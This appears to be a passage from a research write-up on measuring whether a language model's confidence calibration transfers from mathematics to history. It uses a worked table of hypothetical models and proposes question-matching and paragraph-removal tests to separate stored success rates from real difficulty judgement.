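Two tests with the same accuracy can still contain different mixtures of easy and hard questions, so a fairer comparison would match individual questions. Imagine a model that gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, in both mathematics and history. The mathematics test is 80% easy questions, so accuracy is 78%. The history test is only 20% easy questions, so accuracy is 42%. Confidence training took place only in mathematics. Four possible models might state the following confidence:

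| Source of confidence | Maths, easy | Maths, hard | History, easy | History, hard | Average, maths test | Average, history test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stored success rate | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Stored rates for kinds of maths question | 90% | 30% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Rough sense of difficulty | 85% | 50% | 85% | 50% | 78% | 57% |
| General uncertainty | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 42% |

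All four models have the right average confidence in mathematics. On the history test, the model with a rough sense of difficulty is overconfident by 15 points, but only because that test has more hard questions. It judges history questions exactly as well as mathematics questions, so the gap is not a failure to transfer. Comparing questions of similar difficulty across the two subjects would show this. It would also identify the model with stored rates for mathematics, whose confidence separates easy from hard questions in mathematics but not in history.

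To run this test on a real model, researchers could have it answer every question 50 times and record its success rate on each. They would then pair each history question with a mathematics question with about the same success rate, and discard any questions left unmatched. With 50 attempts, an estimated rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so some pairs would match only by chance. Measuring confidence and accuracy on new attempts would keep those chance matches from distorting the result.

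The paired questions should also have the same format, because guessing succeeds 25% of the time on four-option questions and almost never on open ones. Ideally, the model's answers would also be equally consistent across repeated attempts at each question. If it gives 50 different wrong answers to one question and the same wrong answer 50 times to another, its success rate is zero on both, but only on the first can it use the variation in its answers as a sign that it can't answer correctly.

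Matching can't separate a model that has stored one success rate from a model that can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, because both would state the same confidence on every question. Telling them apart would require a change that makes the difficulty obvious, such as removing a paragraph that the answer depends on, as Damani et al. did with HotpotQA. A model that relied on a stored rate would keep its old confidence, while one that couldn't judge the difficulty before should become less confident.
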